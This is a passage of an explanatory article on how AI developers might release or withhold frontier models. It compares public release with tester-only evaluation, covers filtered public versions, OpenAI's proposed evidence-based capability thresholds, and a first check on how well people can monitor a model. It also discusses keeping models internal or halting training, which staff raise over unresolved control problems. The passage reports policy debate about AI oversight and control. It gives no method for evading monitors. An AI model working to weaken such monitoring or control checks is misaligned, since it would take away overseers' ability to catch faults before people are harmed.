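Public use could reveal faults that testers would miss. A fault that appears once in ten million ordinary conversations takes about 30 million conversations to show up reliably. At a million conversations a day, the public would reach that number in 30 days, while testers having a thousand a day would need 82 years.

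The drawback is that the public would bear the harm while the developer learned. Patel would let companies add filters first, and cites Claude Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos. But public use of the filtered version would reveal less about how the unfiltered version behaves when it helps build its successor.

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that depend on evidence instead of a fixed number of days. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each agreed level of capability (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Evidence-based thresholds could give a developer as much time as it needs to learn, but the delay could be very long, and OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or how to pass the check.

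Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further. According to Mills, they and other researchers are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. A developer that kept a model internal could still learn from its staff's use, but not from the variety of people and attacks that public release brings. Companies could sell products built with the models, much as OpenAI suggested in 2025, giving the public some of the benefits without direct access. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

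If companies stopped training, researchers would have time to understand existing models before new ones replaced them. The companies would give up the benefits of better models and might lose their lead to a competitor that carried on. They would also learn nothing directly about faults that appear only in more capable systems. Some of the staff who spoke to Axios think the control problems are fixable, while others aren't convinced and want training to stop.
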